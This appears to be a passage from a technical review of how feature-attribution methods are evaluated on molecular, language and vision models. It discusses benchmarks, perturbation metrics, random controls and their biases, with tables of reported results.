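The same precaution fails in another network that Matuszek and colleagues built on a more common architecture. This network detects a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen) together with a fluorine atom, and it represents oxygen internally as a row of zeros. Masking the oxygen therefore changes nothing, even though the detection depends on the oxygen being present. This is probably part of the reason that integrated gradients, Shapley value sampling and gradient times input all fail to credit the carbonyl oxygen.

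That network also shows a flaw in B-XAIC's check for molecules without the pattern. The 14 original networks always output 0 on such molecules, and nearly every method passed. In the new network, a carbonyl group without fluorine raises the output, but not enough for a positive answer. A faithful attribution should mark that group, but marking it makes the attribution fail the check. PGExplainer passed because its training had collapsed and it gave every atom the same score.

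Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods and make no claim about how often these failures occur in trained networks. The 14 main networks test only joint evidence within a motif and redundant evidence across copies. None adds up small contributions from every atom, as logP requires. A network with hand-set weights could also do this, by looking up each atom's Crippen type and summing the contributions.

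### From atom scores to fragment scores

Chemists rarely change a molecule one atom at a time, so a score per fragment is more useful to them than a score per atom. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner compared two ways to compute fragment scores. In the first, they trained a network on atoms and combined the atom scores afterward. In the second, they trained it on a graph whose nodes were fragments. Both methods used BRICS, a set of 16 rules for cutting a molecule at bonds chemists could plausibly form in a synthesis.

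Combining atom scores involves two choices. One can add the scores with their signs or add their absolute values, and one can divide by the number of atoms or not. Suppose a molecule has these three fragments:

| Fragment | Atom scores | Signed sum | Signed mean | Absolute sum | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.6, 0.5, −0.5, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | **2.70** | **0.45** |
| B | 0.15 for each of five atoms | **0.75** | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
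| C | 0.4 for one atom | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each fragment comes first under at least one rule. The choice of rule also mattered in practice. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner tested inhibitors of two enzymes, BACE and PTR1, and recorded how often the top-ranked fragment contained a group that earlier research had linked to activity.

| Rule | BACE hit rate | PTR1 hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.399 | 0.783 |
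| Signed mean | 0.223 | 0.696 |
| Absolute sum | 0.426 | 0.783 |
| Absolute mean | 0.257 | 0.739 |
| Network trained on fragments | 0.277 | 0.783 |

On BACE, the rules range from barely above the chance rate of about 0.19 to more than twice that rate. Part of the variation arises because positive and negative atom scores cancel when summed, and 52 percent of the BACE fragments contain both. To measure how much remains after cancellation, Lopes Almeida and Pöhner divide the absolute value of the summed scores by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio averaged 0.73 for all BACE fragments and 0.43 for those with six atoms. The PTR1 results provide little evidence about the rules, because the test set has only 23 molecules and no method could reach a rate above 0.783.

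One can make the two choices according to the question being asked, although Lopes Almeida and Pöhner argue that no theory settles them. If contributions are additive, the signed sum is the effect of removing the whole fragment, so positive and negative contributions should cancel. For ethanol as a whole, the signed sum is −0.001, which is right because the three groups together hardly change logP. The absolute sum of 1.11 measures the total size of the contributions, regardless of sign. This might help a chemist who plans to change only part of the molecule, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing anything.

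They present the network trained on fragments as free of such choices. However, each fragment enters it as 34 numbers, each with its own attribution, and they sum these signed attributions to get one score. Positive and negative attributions can therefore still cancel within a fragment, but the score doesn't show it. Matuszek and colleagues, by contrast, add absolute values when they combine an atom's features. The fragment network is also a different model, so its attributions don't explain the atom network.

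The hit rates have limits too. Hydroxyethylamine, the best-known active group in BACE inhibitors, occurs in 52 percent of the test molecules, but BRICS cuts through it every time, so no fragment contains the whole group. A method could therefore mark every atom of the group correctly and still register no hit.

A third dataset concerns whether compounds pass from the blood into the brain. This depends on properties of the whole molecule, so there is no motif to find. One such property is polar surface area, the part of the molecule's surface that belongs mostly to oxygen and nitrogen atoms. A large polar area makes passage harder. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner therefore check whether the top-ranked fragment has a low polar surface area when the network predicts that a compound gets through, and a high one when it predicts that the compound does not. The fragment network met this criterion for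 69 percent of 166 test molecules, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The test is a sensible idea for a property without a motif, but it is easy to pass. The networks predict passage for most of the test molecules, so always choosing the least polar fragment would succeed on most of them without using the network. This would be a more demanding control than a random one. The networks also predicted poorly, with a Matthews correlation (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for chance) of at most 0.29. Finally, the test is based only on the top-ranked fragment, although the property depends on all of them. Since polar surface area is a sum over atoms, one could instead compare each fragment's area with its attribution, as the logP benchmark does for atoms.

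Lopes Almeida and Pöhner also report the Gini index of each attribution. They treat higher values as better because a chemist can't act on a map in which everything matters a little, though they acknowledge that each score in such a map may be correct. For passage into the brain, training on fragments raised the index, corrected for the number of units, from 0.26 to 0.48. If this property depends on the whole molecule, the map may have become easier to use without becoming more faithful.

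## Evaluation on language models

A language model's answer can depend on a single word or on hundreds, so a test of feature attributions that works for one prompt may fail on another.

| Text | What supports the output | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A passage that contradicts the model's memory | One answer word | Concentrated |
| A long review, classified by sentiment | Many opinion words | Additive, partly redundant |
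| The phrase "not bad" | Both words together | Joint |
| Several passages that state the same answer | Any one of them | Redundant |
| A passage that states a fact the model knows | The passage or the model's weights | Redundant, with one copy that no ablation can remove |

### When one word decides the answer

Attributions are easiest to test on passages that contradict the model's memory, because the answer shows which source the model used. Sun and colleagues built their 2025 framework for highlight explanations on such passages. In one example, a model has learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but the passage places it in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and a correct attribution should rank the passage's tokens highly, especially "Ankara".

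The framework has four set-ups: one passage that contradicts the model, one irrelevant passage that contains a distracting answer, two passages that contradict the model in different ways, and one irrelevant passage paired with a contradicting one. It also tests the two-passage inputs in reverse order.

Sun and colleagues score attributions in three ways. The rank margin compares how highly an attribution ranks the passage when the model answers from it and when it answers from memory. If the passage's tokens have an average rank of 4 in the first case and 7 in the second, the margin is 3. Another score checks whether the answer word itself ranks highest. The third, simulatability, tests whether the top k tokens reveal which source the model used. One version is

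normalized mutual information = I(Y; X) / H(Y)

where X is the list of the k highest attributions in the passage, Y is the source the model used, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing X. The value is 0 if the attributions carry no information about the source and 1 if they determine it.

Mutual information measures what a statistical procedure could learn from the attributions, which may differ from what a reader would conclude. It does not depend on the direction of the relationship. An attribution that always gave the passage high scores when the model had not used it, and low scores when it had, would get a perfect 1, but a reader would be wrong every time. The rank margin would be negative in this case, so the two scores work best together.

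Across five language models and four datasets, MechLight performed best of four methods. It computes token scores from the attention heads that matter most for using context. But all four methods became less accurate as the context grew. When there were two passages, token ablation and integrated gradients favored the later one, while attention weights and MechLight favored the earlier one. A study that kept the passages in a fixed order could mistake such a position bias for accuracy whenever the model happened to use the favored passage. A single word decided the answer in these tests, so distributed evidence can't explain the failures.

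### Facts the model already knows

Removing a passage may not change a model's answer if the model learned the same information in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage stating that a certain function works in version 1 of the pandas programming library. A model that learned this in training gives the same answer without the passage, so the passage gets a low attribution although it supports the answer. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then remove the one a user needs to check the answer.

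Shapley values divide credit sensibly among ten copies of the same evidence in a text, but they don't help when the model also stores that evidence in its weights. The model's output for an empty context x′ then already equals its output for the full context x. Since f(x) − f(x′) is 0, attributions that satisfy completeness must sum to 0.

Two common scores for this task are Drop@k, which is the fall in the log probability of the response after removing the top k passages, and the linear datamodeling score, which compares predicted and observed outputs for random subsets. Trinh and colleagues point out that both depend on removals, so a method can rank well on them while its attributions change with what the model knows. Suppose passage A states a known fact and passage B only affects the wording:

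| Passages present | Log probability of the response |
|---|---|
| A and B | −0.10 |
| B only | −0.10 |
| A only | −0.15 |
| Neither | −0.15 |

Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.05. These scores earn it the best possible Drop@1 and a perfect datamodeling score, while an attribution that ranks A first gets a Drop@1 of 0. Drop@1 and the datamodeling score both favor leave-one-out because all three measure the effect of removal. None of them shows that a model without the prior knowledge would need A to answer correctly.

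Trinh and colleagues therefore compare a base model with a version fine-tuned on the relevant documents, and they measure correct answers instead of probabilities. On the base model, they compute

utility = (accuracy with top k only − accuracy with no context) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without top k) / gain

where the gain is the accuracy with the full context minus the accuracy with none. The base-model score is the geometric mean of the two. A separate consistency score compares the rankings of passages for the base model and the fine-tuned one, with most of the weight on the top ranks. These are results for Llama 3 8B:

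| Method | Consistency | Base-model score, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite (linear fit to random ablations) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| AttriBoT (approximate leave-one-out) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM (search with leave-one-out scores) | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

A different method ranks first at each value of k. The measurements are also coarse. For every method except TokenShapley, utility and removal impact are multiples of one eighth, up to rounding, which would happen if the full context raised accuracy by only eight times the smallest recorded increment. Some gaps in the table may therefore reflect a single increment.

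The base-model score has the same weakness as other top-k scores when evidence is distributed. At k = 1, removal impact is 0 if two passages each state the answer, and utility is 0 if the answer needs both passages. In either case, the geometric mean is 0, even for a correct attribution. This matters for datasets such as HotpotQA, which Trinh and colleagues also use, because its questions combine facts from several documents.

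They treat low consistency as a fault because, they argue, a passage that contributes should do so whether or not the model also knows its content. But fine-tuning may change how the model uses the passage, and a faithful attribution should then change too. The consistency score is better understood as a test of whether an attribution tracks support for the answer. That property is different from faithfulness, and it is often the one that users of retrieved documents care about. The score also needs a random control, because two unrelated rankings of six passages would have a consistency of about 0.32.

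In the last part of the study, Trinh and colleagues test whether attributions can be used to identify where the knowledge came from. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of fine-tuning. They convert each method's scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage with more than an equal share of the attribution is labeled as information from the context, and any other passage as knowledge in the weights. They conclude that none of the methods can separate the two sources. The scores alone give little basis for doing so, since a low score can mean that the passage's content is already in the weights, that another passage repeats it or that the passage is irrelevant.

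### Dependence between reasoning steps

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each step is output that becomes part of the input for every later step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that attributes each step to the prompt and the steps before it.

AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, such as a sentence of the prompt or a reasoning step, and records how the average log probability of the tokens in each later step changes. It then fits a linear model to the results. In the default version, with one removal per unit and no penalty on the coefficients, the model fits exactly, so every attribution is a leave-one-out value.

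Wei and colleagues measure whether a step depends on few or many earlier units by dividing the entropy of its attributions by the highest value possible for that number of units. This normalized entropy runs from 0, for dependence on a single unit, to 1, for equal dependence on all units. With Shapley values, the concentrated toy model has a normalized entropy of 0.36, the joint model 0.54, the redundant model 0.77 and the additive model 0.97.

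The division doesn't make steps at different positions fully comparable. Appending 80 inert elements to the additive model lowers its value from 0.97 to 0.63, although the model still uses the same elements. A step late in a long chain may therefore appear more selective only because more irrelevant text precedes it.

Redundancy is a greater problem because leave-one-out values miss repeated evidence. In the redundant model, these values are all 0, which leaves the entropy undefined. In the earlier example with ten copies and a minor eleventh element, only the eleventh has a nonzero value, so the entropy is 0 and the model appears to depend on that element alone. A chain of thought that restates an intermediate result several times could produce this error.

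Wei and colleagues ran AttriCoT on four open models and five datasets and found that dependence is mostly local but has a long tail. A step's importance to later steps falls quickly over the first few steps and then levels off. This average could come from many weak long-range links or a few strong ones, and the entropy of individual steps distinguishes the two. The models also seem to return to the prompt, whose relative importance starts high, declines as the chain develops and rises again in the middle or later part. Wei and colleagues tentatively interpret this rise as the model checking its answer against the question.

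The average absolute attribution is lower for datasets with longer chains. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it falls from 0.21 on school-level mathematics to 0.03 on graduate-level science questions. This doesn't show that the dependence is more diffuse, because one strong link among a hundred units has the same average as a hundred links that are each a hundredth as strong.

To test the attributions, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20 percent of the earlier units in order of rank and computed the area under the drop in log probability. On the school-level mathematics problems, AttriCoT's area was 3 to 19 percent larger than that of its closest competitor, Thought Anchors, which measures changes in the whole distribution over next tokens. On logic puzzles, the two areas were almost equal. The test favors AttriCoT, which ranks units by the same change in log probability that the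 test measures, so its first removal is the best possible one. The comparison includes no random ranking, and because it stops at 20 percent, it would miss evidence repeated across more than 20 percent of the units.

A second version of AttriCoT also removes random pairs of units, which improves the area on the mathematics problems by less than 1 percent. With 100 units, it tests 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so it would rarely remove both copies of a repeated result together. Even when it did, the linear model couldn't represent the interaction between them.

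### Removing tokens at random in proportion to their scores

When a text has many relevant words, as a long review does, an evaluation needs to remove a lot of text, and a ranking alone does not show how much more one word matters than another. Soft perturbation uses the sizes of the attributions. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* introduced it as a way to mask parts of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The version for generative models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) keeps or zeroes whole embeddings. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding with probability 0.8.

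Let D be the distance between the model's output distributions for the original and the perturbed text, and D₀ the distance when all embeddings are zero. The two scores are

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D̄ / D₀

Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. D̄ is the Hellinger distance when each token is removed with a probability equal to its score. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

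Soft-NS is flawed because attributions with a higher average score keep more text. In the additive toy model, the Shapley values average 0.05, so soft perturbation keeps one of the 20 elements on average and preserves 0.058 of the output. Random scores between 0 and 1 keep ten elements on average and preserve 0.50. The random attribution gets a Soft-NS more than eight times as high as the correct one. It also scores higher on Soft-NC, where a higher average removes more text.

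Huang and Chan found the same bias on IMDb film reviews. The table shows the original Soft-NS for Llama 3.1 8B and the range of the corrected score across that model and Mistral 7B. Grad-ELLM, their own attribution method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Words kept, original | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.481–0.590 |
| Random control | 80 | 0.132 | 0.401–0.551 |
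| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.463–0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.482–0.574 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 21 | 0.087 | 0.479–0.568 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.484–0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.495–0.603 |
| Value Zeroing (ablation inside the model) | 8 | 0.032 | 0.526–0.592 |

Random scores rank second under the original metric but last on both models after the correction. Attention and Value Zeroing, which ranked at the bottom before the correction, rank in the top two on both models after it.

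The corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, make every method keep or remove the same expected share of tokens, π:

1. Start with attributions sᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a target π, for example 0.25.
3. Find the exponent α for which the average of sᵢ^α equals π.
4. Use sᵢ^α as the probability of keeping each token (for π-Soft-NS) or removing it (for π-Soft-NC), and average the score over 15 random perturbations.
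5. Repeat for π = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, then take the area under the curve.

Matching the average removes the main bias, but the result still depends on how one scales the attributions in step 1. At π = 0.5, the additive model's Shapley values of 0.07 and 0.03 become probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which preserve 0.52 of the output. Multiplying the same values by ten first makes α equal to 1 and the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which preserve 0.58. An attribution that gives almost 1 to the ten larger elements and almost 0 to the others preserves 0.70. Huang and Chan describe attributions that do well as calibrated probabilities of importance, but in this model all-or-nothing scores do better on the metric than proportional ones. Scores of exactly 0 stay at 0 under any exponent, so an attribution with many zeros can't reach a high π.

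They interpret the curves as showing how an attribution organizes the evidence. A high π-Soft-NS at small π indicates compact evidence, where a few tokens are enough. A high π-Soft-NC at many values of π indicates broad coverage. Random scores are dense, giving many tokens substantial values, but unselective. They have the lowest average π-Soft-NS on both models, so the metrics don't reward density alone.

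The experiments, on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets, support only part of this distinction. Attribution methods generally beat the random control only when π is above 0.5. At small π, where compact evidence should appear, they have no advantage. Huang and Chan do not settle whether this is because the models need more context to do the task or because the attributions rank the top tokens wrongly.

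Grad-ELLM has the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models, and Huang and Chan conclude that it covers the evidence broadly. But its lead is fragile. On one model it averages 0.919, compared with 0.887 for the runner-up, DeepLIFT. This average includes a value of 2.398 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, because π-Soft-NC can exceed 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM comes fourth. On the other model it leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003, and random scores reach 0.499 against its 0.520. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also set the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines to whichever number did best on these metrics.

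Grad-ELLM ranks lower on deletion and insertion curves, especially insertion. The Grad-ELLM paper attributes this to the method's dense scores, since a little noise can change the order of tokens with nearly equal scores. This explanation is reasonable when evidence is spread evenly over many words, because the order of nearly tied words then matters little but can still change a curve.

The ranking also depends on whether attention is allowed to change during the test. Changing a token's embedding may also change how the model distributes its attention. Huang and Chan repeated the tests with attention fixed at its original values, so that only the content of the tokens changed. Grad-ELLM's average π-Soft-NC then fell to seventh of nine methods on one model but stayed first on the other.

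### Giving more weight to small selections

The area under a π-Soft curve counts every share of the text equally, so half of it comes from perturbations that keep more than half the tokens. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same issue of how to weight selections of different sizes, but for attributions of a language model's internal parts, such as attention heads and neurons. These attributions give one ranking for a whole task instead of one per text.

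Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by gradient descent. At each step, it draws a random number k and computes a soft selection

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is the constant that makes the αᵢ sum to k. Each component keeps a share αᵢ of its normal value and takes the rest from a run on a contrasting input. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, the same scores have to work for selections of every size, and a larger selection always contains the smaller ones, like nested dolls. This is a limit for models such as the earlier example in which the best single element isn't part of the best pair.

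The standard benchmark keeps ten different shares of the components in turn, from 0.1 to 100 percent, and measures the area under the resulting curve. Arora and colleagues note that the shares are spaced roughly logarithmically but the area is computed on a linear axis, so large selections dominate the score. A random ranking scores about 0.25 between the 50 and 100 percent points only because the final selection contains every component. They propose compactness, a measure that uses a logarithmic axis and records how often the model ranks the original answer above the contrasting one.

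| Share of components kept | Weight in the linear area | Weight in the log-scaled area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1% | 1% | 33% |
| 1–10% | 9% | 33% |
| 10–100% | 90% | 33% |

The logarithmic axis gives two-thirds of the weight to selections of at most a tenth of the components. This makes small selections visible but also brings back the bias against distributed evidence. Suppose the rankings for two models are both perfect, but one model needs 0.1 percent of its components to answer correctly and the other needs 10 percent. Their log-scaled areas are 1 and 0.38, while their linear areas are about 1 and 0.93. As with comprehensiveness at a small k, most of the difference reflects how concentrated the model's computation is.

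Matryoshka attribution beat every tested baseline on the benchmark's linear score, and the differences were statistically significant. It averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Averages can exceed 1 because the benchmark measures the gap between two raw outputs, and a partial selection can produce a larger gap than the full model. A very large value at one size can therefore offset poor results at another, which is the other reason Arora and colleagues introduced compactness.

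Training draws k uniformly, so about 90 percent of training steps keep more than a tenth of the components. It therefore emphasizes nearly the same values of k as the linear area does. Because the method partly optimizes for a good linear score, compactness is a somewhat more independent check.

### Rewriting text to change the answer

Zeroed embeddings and mask tokens make the text unnatural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to keep the altered text natural by having a second language model, the editor, rewrite it.

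The editor was trained to restore texts with 5 to 50 percent of their tokens masked, given the masked text and its label. During evaluation, it receives the opposite label. If the tested model classifies a review as positive, the evaluator masks the 10 percent of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and the editor fills the gaps to make the review negative. If the prediction doesn't change, the evaluator masks another 10 percent, up to a total of 50 percent. The attribution method that needs the fewest masked tokens to change the prediction counts as the most faithful.

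To check whether the rewritten texts were natural, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted how many had a lower likelihood under the tested model than 99 percent of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, 93 to 100 percent of texts with mask or "unknown" tokens fell below this threshold, compared with 1 to 11 percent of rewritten texts. For a version fine-tuned on the task, at most 2.3 percent of texts fell below it under any replacement, including mask tokens. The likelihood check therefore can't distinguish natural from unnatural text for the fine-tuned model.

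The next table gives the average percentage of tokens masked for the fine-tuned model, with the range over three editors.

| Method | SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDb (long film reviews) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 32.2–34.8 | 29.1–32.4 | 42.9–45.1 |
| Erasure (leave-one-out) | 33.4–36.6 | 32.7–34.4 | 42.0–43.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5–41.8 | 36.1–36.5 | 42.2–44.6 |
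| Integrated gradients | 43.7–45.8 | 42.5–44.3 | 43.8–46.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1–45.9 | 43.3–44.2 | 44.0–46.5 |
| Random control | 44.3–46.0 | 42.7–43.8 | 44.0–46.0 |

On the film reviews, gradient norms and erasure clearly beat the random control. Integrated gradients didn't, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated its path with only five steps, which may be too few. On AG News, no method beat the random control by more than about 3 points, possibly because many words in a news item indicate its topic. The 50 percent limit also makes the differences smaller, since a text whose prediction never changes counts the same as one whose prediction changes at the last step.

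The test does not measure the effect of removing evidence, because the editor is given the target answer and can write new evidence for it. In "the film is good", replacing "is" with "isn't" reverses the sentiment, although "is" contributed little to the original prediction. An attribution can therefore score well by highlighting places where an edit has a large effect. In a long review with dozens of positive words, a few strongly negative insertions might change the prediction while most of the original evidence remains.

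Later work, such as the retrieval infill in ICE, has tried to keep text natural without adding evidence for the opposite answer. Huang and Chan acknowledge that soft perturbation still produces unnatural inputs and suggest combining their control over how much text remains with more natural replacements.

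## Evaluation on vision models

An image usually contains more evidence than a classifier needs. Neighboring patches of fur look almost alike, so they provide much of the same evidence. A network may recognize a dog from its face, ears or legs, and a photograph may contain several dogs. In other images, the evidence is spread over a large area. For example, gravel can fill the whole frame, and some diseases change an entire organ slightly instead of producing one visible lesion.

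*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) measures how little of an image a network needs. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask that preserves the network's output when a mixture of blur and distorted image content replaces everything outside it. On ten photographs, masks covering an average of 1.7 percent of the image kept the class probability of the vision transformer ViT-S/16 at 0.93 when the rest was blurred. The probability was 0.68 when the rest was grey, so the blurred surroundings supplied part of the evidence.

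In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, the SEAMS mask covers only one or a few of them, because one is enough for the prediction. DAVE, a gradient-based method for transformers, highlights them all. Both maps can be correct, since the mask shows a sufficient set of pixels and DAVE's map shows every region that influences the output. DAVE would still score higher if the maps were compared with an annotation that marks every strawberry.

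SEAMS masks also differ between networks. The masks for ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny have an intersection over union of 0.13, compared with about 0.6 for repeated runs on one network. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. But when ViT-S/16 is given only the top tenth of the pixels, its class probability is 60.3 percent with ConvNeXt-Tiny's mask and 58.8 percent with its own. ViT-S/16 can evidently use either set of pixels, so the low overlap may only mean that many different sets are enough for classification.

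### Scattered pixels and whole patches

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and needs a value at every pixel. Blanking a patch creates sharp borders that the filters respond to. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token. Attention works with any number of tokens, so evaluators could leave some out, but replacing pixels lets them run the same test on both kinds of network.

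The effect of blackening pixels on a network depends on how scattered they are. ViT-S/16 divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Blackening a random 1 percent of the pixels alters at least one pixel in 92 percent of the patches, so nearly every token changes. Blackening about as many pixels in whole patches changes only two tokens. In the convolutional network ResNet-50, whose first layer processes windows of 7 × 7 pixels, the scattered pixels fall into 39 percent of the windows.

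Integrated gradients tends to produce speckled maps and Grad-CAM smooth ones, so a removal test partly compares the shapes of the maps. Redundant evidence adds to the problem, because the model's output may not fall until most of the object is removed.

### Random pixels against top-ranked pixels

Trędowicz and colleagues include a random control in a test that keeps 10 or 20 percent of the pixels and fills in the rest with ROAD's noisy interpolation. The table gives the average class probability of ViT-S/16 on 100 images.

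| Pixels kept | 10% kept | 20% kept |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS, computed on ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 81.3% |
| SEAMS, computed on ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 79.0% |
| Random pixels | 51.6% | 66.1% |
| Integrated gradients, computed on ConvNeXt-Tiny | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Integrated gradients, computed on ViT-S/16 | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Square at the center | 13.5% | 33.7% |

On ViT-S/16, random pixels score 51.6 percent at the 10 percent level, compared with 40.8 percent for an integrated-gradients map computed for a different network. ViT-S/16's own map scores only 28.3 percent at that level, but it scores higher than random pixels at 20 percent. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the network's own map is slightly ahead of random pixels at 10 percent (47.1 against 43.9) and clearly ahead at 20 percent.

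The infill explains part of the random pixels' success. Keeping a random tenth of the pixels leaves about 26 original pixels in every patch, and 57 percent of the missing pixels touch one that remains. Interpolation can then rebuild something like a 71 × 71 version of the photograph. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore call scattered pixels the best case for ROAD's infill and don't treat them as a lower limit. A fairer control would shift each attribution map by a random distance, which preserves its clustering but moves it off the evidence.

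Even without infill, random patches can preserve more of the output than the patches a correct attribution ranks highest, if neighboring patches are redundant. Suppose 20 patches form five groups of four neighbors, and a group contributes to the output if at least one of its patches is present. One group contributes 0.24 and the others 0.19 each. The Shapley values are 0.06 for each patch in the strongest group and 0.0475 for every other patch, so a correct ranking puts the strongest group's four patches first. Keeping only those four preserves 0.24 of the output. On average, four random patches come from 3.1 different groups and preserve 0.62.

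The result reverses when patches are removed instead of kept. Removing the top four patches lowers the output by 0.24, while removing four random ones almost never lowers it, because all four would have to come from one group. Scattered selections therefore score better on tests that keep pixels, while selections that cover all the copies in one place score better on tests that remove them.

The same kind of reversal occurs on real images. The next table gives results for the larger transformer ViT-B/16, again with ROAD's infill. The removal column gives the area under the class probability curve, in percent, as top-ranked pixels are removed.

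| Method | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| A-LRP (relevance propagation) | 54.8 | 66.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ (optimized mask) | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad (gradients of attention) | 26.0 | 23.2 |

Of the ten methods tested, DAVE and A-LRP rank second and third when the test keeps the top-ranked pixels, but take the last two places when it removes them. LeGrad ties for first under removal and ranks eighth when the pixels are kept. Redundant evidence would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how well ROAD fills in scattered and contiguous gaps.

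SEAMS has an advantage in the first column because it optimizes for keeping the output. On a network that wasn't used to make the mask, its lead over random pixels is 9 to 10 points at 10 percent. The fixed budget also penalizes very compact masks. When Trędowicz and colleagues optimized for 500 steps instead of 50, the masks became sparser and the score at 10 percent fell from 79.6 to 73.1. They explain that a sparser mask ranks fewer pixels, so it gives little guidance on how to fill the rest of the budget.

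### Random controls on pruned transformers

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, uses random controls to compare attributions across models. The study prunes vision transformers, meaning that it sets most of their weights to zero, and asks whether the pruned models are easier to interpret. One test computes deletion and insertion areas on 2,000 images, replacing pixels with zeros in 224 equal steps. These are the results for DeiT-III, with the area for the attribution map first and the area for a random map second:

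| Model | Confidence on full image | Deletion, map / random | Insertion, map / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.216 / 0.394 | 0.599 / 0.394 |
| Fine-tuned, not pruned | 0.889 | 0.210 / 0.385 | 0.708 / 0.384 |
| 70% pruned, fine-tuned | 0.857 | 0.180 / 0.317 | 0.662 / 0.316 |
| 90% pruned, fine-tuned | 0.591 | 0.084 / 0.093 | 0.354 / 0.093 |

Random maps have nearly the same area on both curves, as expected. The most heavily pruned model has by far the best (lowest) raw deletion area, but its random maps score almost as well because its confidence collapses whichever pixels are removed. Zhang therefore interprets the low area as a sign of fragility. In a separate test that replaced a random tenth of each model's internal nodes with their average values, the pruned model kept 2 percent of its accuracy, while the original kept 76 percent.

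The shrinking lead over random maps on deletion also doesn't show that the maps became worse. Random maps have a deletion area of only 0.093 on the 90 percent pruned model, and an area cannot fall below 0, so no map can beat them by more than that. Insertion leaves more room for a lead, and there the pruned model's maps beat random ones by 0.261, compared with 0.205 for the original model. Fine-tuning alone raises the insertion area from 0.599 to 0.708, but when Zhang divides by the model's confidence, the increase is much smaller, from 0.770 to 0.790.

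### Eleven methods on photographs and medical images

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compare 11 attribution methods in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a paper for a 2026 workshop on explainable computer vision. They test the methods on three networks: ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They use ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets, and score only correctly classified images.

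The evaluation uses six scores under three headings. Faithfulness covers infidelity and the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Localization covers PIC and AIC, two curves that track the model's output as the top-ranked regions of a blurred image are restored. PIC tracks the model's confidence, and AIC tracks whether it classifies the image correctly. Robustness covers sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution map when the input changes slightly.

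These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (high is better) | Deletion (low) | PIC (high) | Infidelity (low) | Sensitivity (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.724 | 0.081 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.621 | 0.075 | 0.773 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.545 | 0.086 | 0.196 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.401 | 0.082 | 0.363 |
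| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.624 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Random-direction integrated gradients | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.370 | 0.083 | 0.374 |

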